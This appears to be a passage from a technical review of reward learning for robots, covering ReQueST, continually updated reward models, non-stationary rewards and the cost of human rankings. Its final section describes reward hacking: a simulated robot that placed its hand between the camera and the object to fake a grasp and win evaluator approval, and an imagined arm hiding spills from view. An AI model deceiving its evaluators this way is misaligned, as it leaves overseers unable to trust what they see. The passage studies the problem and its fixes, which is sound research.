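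where $p(\tau)$ is the trajectory's likelihood under the learned model and $Q$ measures how useful a label would be. (Here $\lambda$ sets how realistic the trajectory has to be.) A person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral, the reward model trains on the labels, and the process repeats until the predictions settle.

ReQueST uses four versions of $Q$. The first favours trajectories on which several reward models disagree, the second favours trajectories unlike those already labelled, the third favours low predicted reward in order to find unsafe states, and the fourth favours high predicted reward. The fourth version directs the search towards states where the predicted reward is too high, much as training a policy would, but without moving the robot.

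Reddy and colleagues compared ReQueST with an ordinary loop that labelled the runs of a policy trained on the latest reward. In their navigation test, the agent started in the lower left corner during training, near the goal. At test time it started in the upper right, where there was a trap. The ordinary loop's policy rarely went near the trap during training, so the reward model never learned about it, and the deployed agent failed 75% of the time. With ReQueST, the reward model classified every unsafe state correctly and the agent never entered the trap.

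The ordinary loop's reward also kept rising as the agent moved past the goal. This is the same mistake as in the example of the spoon behind the patient's head, and repeated updates did not fix it. Feedback on the policy's own states corrects the reward only in the states the policies visited.

This comparison was designed to favour ReQueST. Reddy and colleagues arranged the start positions as a sanity check and allowed queries about any position on the map. The users were simulated. ReQueST also did better than the ordinary loop on a car-racing game with camera images, but the best queries there followed the learned world model exactly. ReQueST can therefore query users only about events its model can depict, and a model trained on recordings without spills is unlikely to depict one convincingly.

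### Robots whose rewards keep learning

Many robot systems still train a policy against a fixed reward model. *Large Reward Models* (2026) and *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) both freeze theirs during policy training. *CueLearner* (2025) instead updates its model, which predicts how a person would correct an action. Each correction moves the robot's actions further from the model's training data, so its predictions become less reliable. One of the paper's remedies is to collect new feedback on the corrected actions and retrain the model.

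*Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers the most direct recent comparison. Its reward model uses recent camera images and an instruction to predict the probability that the run will succeed. The model learns from the policy's own runs, including failures, and needs only one success-or-failure label at the end of each run. That label is the training target for the last step. For every earlier step, the target is the prediction that a slowly updated copy of the model makes at the next step, so information about the outcome gradually spreads backward through the run.

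In Wu and colleagues' loop, new runs update the reward model, which then scores experience for the next stage of policy training. On physical manipulation tasks, this raised success by 20–26% over the initial policy and by 8–12% over training with a fixed version of the same reward model. Under unfamiliar conditions, the advantage over the fixed version grew to 15–20%. The researchers matched the amount of data and policy training, so extra practice does not explain the difference.

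But correcting mistakes about the task may explain only some of that difference, because the correct success probability also depends on the policy. If a lid is balanced on the rim of a pot, a clumsy policy might succeed 20% of the time and a skilled one 80%. A fixed prediction of 0.2 becomes wrong as the robot improves, even though the owner's wishes have not changed. RAPL's true reward does not change with the policy, so updates might help RAPL less. The labels also differ from rankings, since a run that briefly enters the forbidden zone affects the reward learned from them only if someone marks the run as a failure.

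*EvoHIL* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) updates a simpler visual reward, a classifier that detects success. During practice, a person confirms successes as they happen. The classifier trains on the confirmed frames as positive examples and on all other frames as provisional negatives. It never uses its own predictions as positive examples, because training on a false success could reinforce the error.

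Two further safeguards limit sudden changes. A new classifier goes into use only if its accuracy on held-out frames exceeds 92%, with both classes weighted equally. The parameters in use then move a tenth of the way toward the new ones. An engineer could add a similar check to RAPL by withholding some of the newest triplets and rejecting any encoder that orders too few of them correctly.

Zhang and colleagues tested the classifier while a small arm learned to push candy and the scene changed twice. By the end, the updated classifier agreed with the human confirmations about 96% of the time on balanced samples, and the original one about 46%, slightly below chance. These figures come from a single run, and the samples were not separate from the accumulated training frames. The result is good evidence that frequent updates can repair a visual reward, but weaker evidence that they can keep up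 with a policy that exploits it, because the main disturbance was a change in the environment.

### An update changes the value of past experience

Soft actor-critic, the algorithm that trained RAPL's simulated policies, learns repeatedly from stored experience. When the encoder changes, the correct reward for each stored moment changes too. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, describes this as a non-stationary reward, one whose definition keeps changing while the policy learns from it. Christiano and colleagues chose training algorithms partly for their ability to cope with this.

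Ibarz and colleagues stored the agent's observations without rewards and computed each reward from the latest model when it was needed, so a correction applied to old experience at once. Zhang and colleagues left stored rewards unchanged, which gives the policy's training a stable history. But a false success recorded early remains a success in the stored data, and the policy can keep learning from it.

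Recomputing would take more work with RAPL, because the engineer would have to keep all the images, re-embed them and solve the transport problems again. With 1,000 stored runs and RAPL's 10 demonstrations, that means 10,000 transport problems after every update. The owner's rankings would remain usable, because they compare videos, not embeddings.

The size of the reward can change too. An update that doubled the typical distance between embeddings would have the same effect as doubling the inverse temperature, even if every ranking stayed the same. Ibarz and colleagues rescaled their reward every 100,000 steps to prevent such changes.

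### The price of a ranking

Tian and colleagues report a rate of about 200 rankings a day for the physical arm, or about two and a half minutes per ranking if a day means eight hours. Raters in the experiments of Christiano and colleagues took three to five seconds per comparison. The difference presumably comes mostly from running the arm and resetting the objects, which take almost no time in a simulator.

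Ten rounds of 20 rankings would take the whole day, not counting the robot's practice time, which can be much longer. In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated robot learned a backflip from about 900 comparisons. These took a person less than an hour, while the policy gathered about 70 hours of experience in a simulation that ran faster than real time. A single physical robot would need the full 70 hours to gather that much experience.

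Choosing questions well might reduce the number needed. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models, drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed, and showed people the pairs on which the models disagreed most. This made results worse on some tasks. Ibarz and colleagues found no improvement over random choice. Disagreement also can't reveal a mistake that all the models share. For a robot, it seems sensible to reserve some questions for the runs with the highest learned reward, as ReQueST does, since a policy is most likely to produce similar behavior.

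The synthetic rankings that Tian and colleagues used on the arm can't replace new human rankings in this loop, because they come from RAPL's own reward. If that reward overrates spills, the synthetic rankings will too, and tuning on them would reinforce the mistake.

### When the person is fooled

Even unlimited rankings would align the reward only with what people judge from the video. In an example from OpenAI, a simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it, and the human evaluators approved.

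More rounds of the same feedback would not have corrected this, because the new clips looked as good to the evaluators as real grasps. An encoder that matched their judgments perfectly would give the false grasp a representation close to that of a real one. Optimization also makes such illusions more likely than in a random collection of videos, because it favours any behaviour the evaluators approve of, whether or not the robot has grasped the object.

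Random rating errors are less serious than a mistake that everyone makes about the same kind of clip, because collecting more answers gradually averages out only the random errors. Christiano and colleagues assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time. If the Bradley-Terry formula gives a probability $P$ for an answer, their model uses $0.9P + 0.05$, which never exceeds 95%. A single careless answer therefore can't push the learned reward to an extreme.

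People can also mislead a robot by trying to help. In the Atari experiments, human raters preferred clips in which the agent seemed to explore in a promising direction. This rewarded repetitive behaviour that led nowhere instead of encouraging exploration. Human feedback gave clearly worse results than the program's feedback in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, although the raters' shaping probably helped in Beamrider. A robot's owner could easily make the same mistake by favouring every clip in which the arm approaches the drawer.

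Missing answers can also distort a reward. Zhang and colleagues point out that a confirmation depends on both whether the robot succeeded and whether the person remembered to confirm it. Suppose runs in bright light succeed 60% of the time and the operator confirms 90% of those successes, while runs in dim light succeed 90% of the time and the operator confirms only half of those successes. The operator then confirms 54% of the runs in bright light and 45% of the runs in dim light, so a classifier trained on confirmations would give bright light the higher reward even though the robot succeeds less often there.

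*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that a policy and its evaluator can settle on a shared error when they adapt to each other. It recommends tying the updates to preferences from outside the loop. OpenAI addressed the false grasp more simply, by adding thick white lines to the scene so that evaluators could judge depth.

The owner of a kitchen robot can also inspect the counter before ranking a run. This corrects the ranking, but if the arm hides a puddle in every frame, the images contain nothing the encoder can learn to associate with the corrected ranking.
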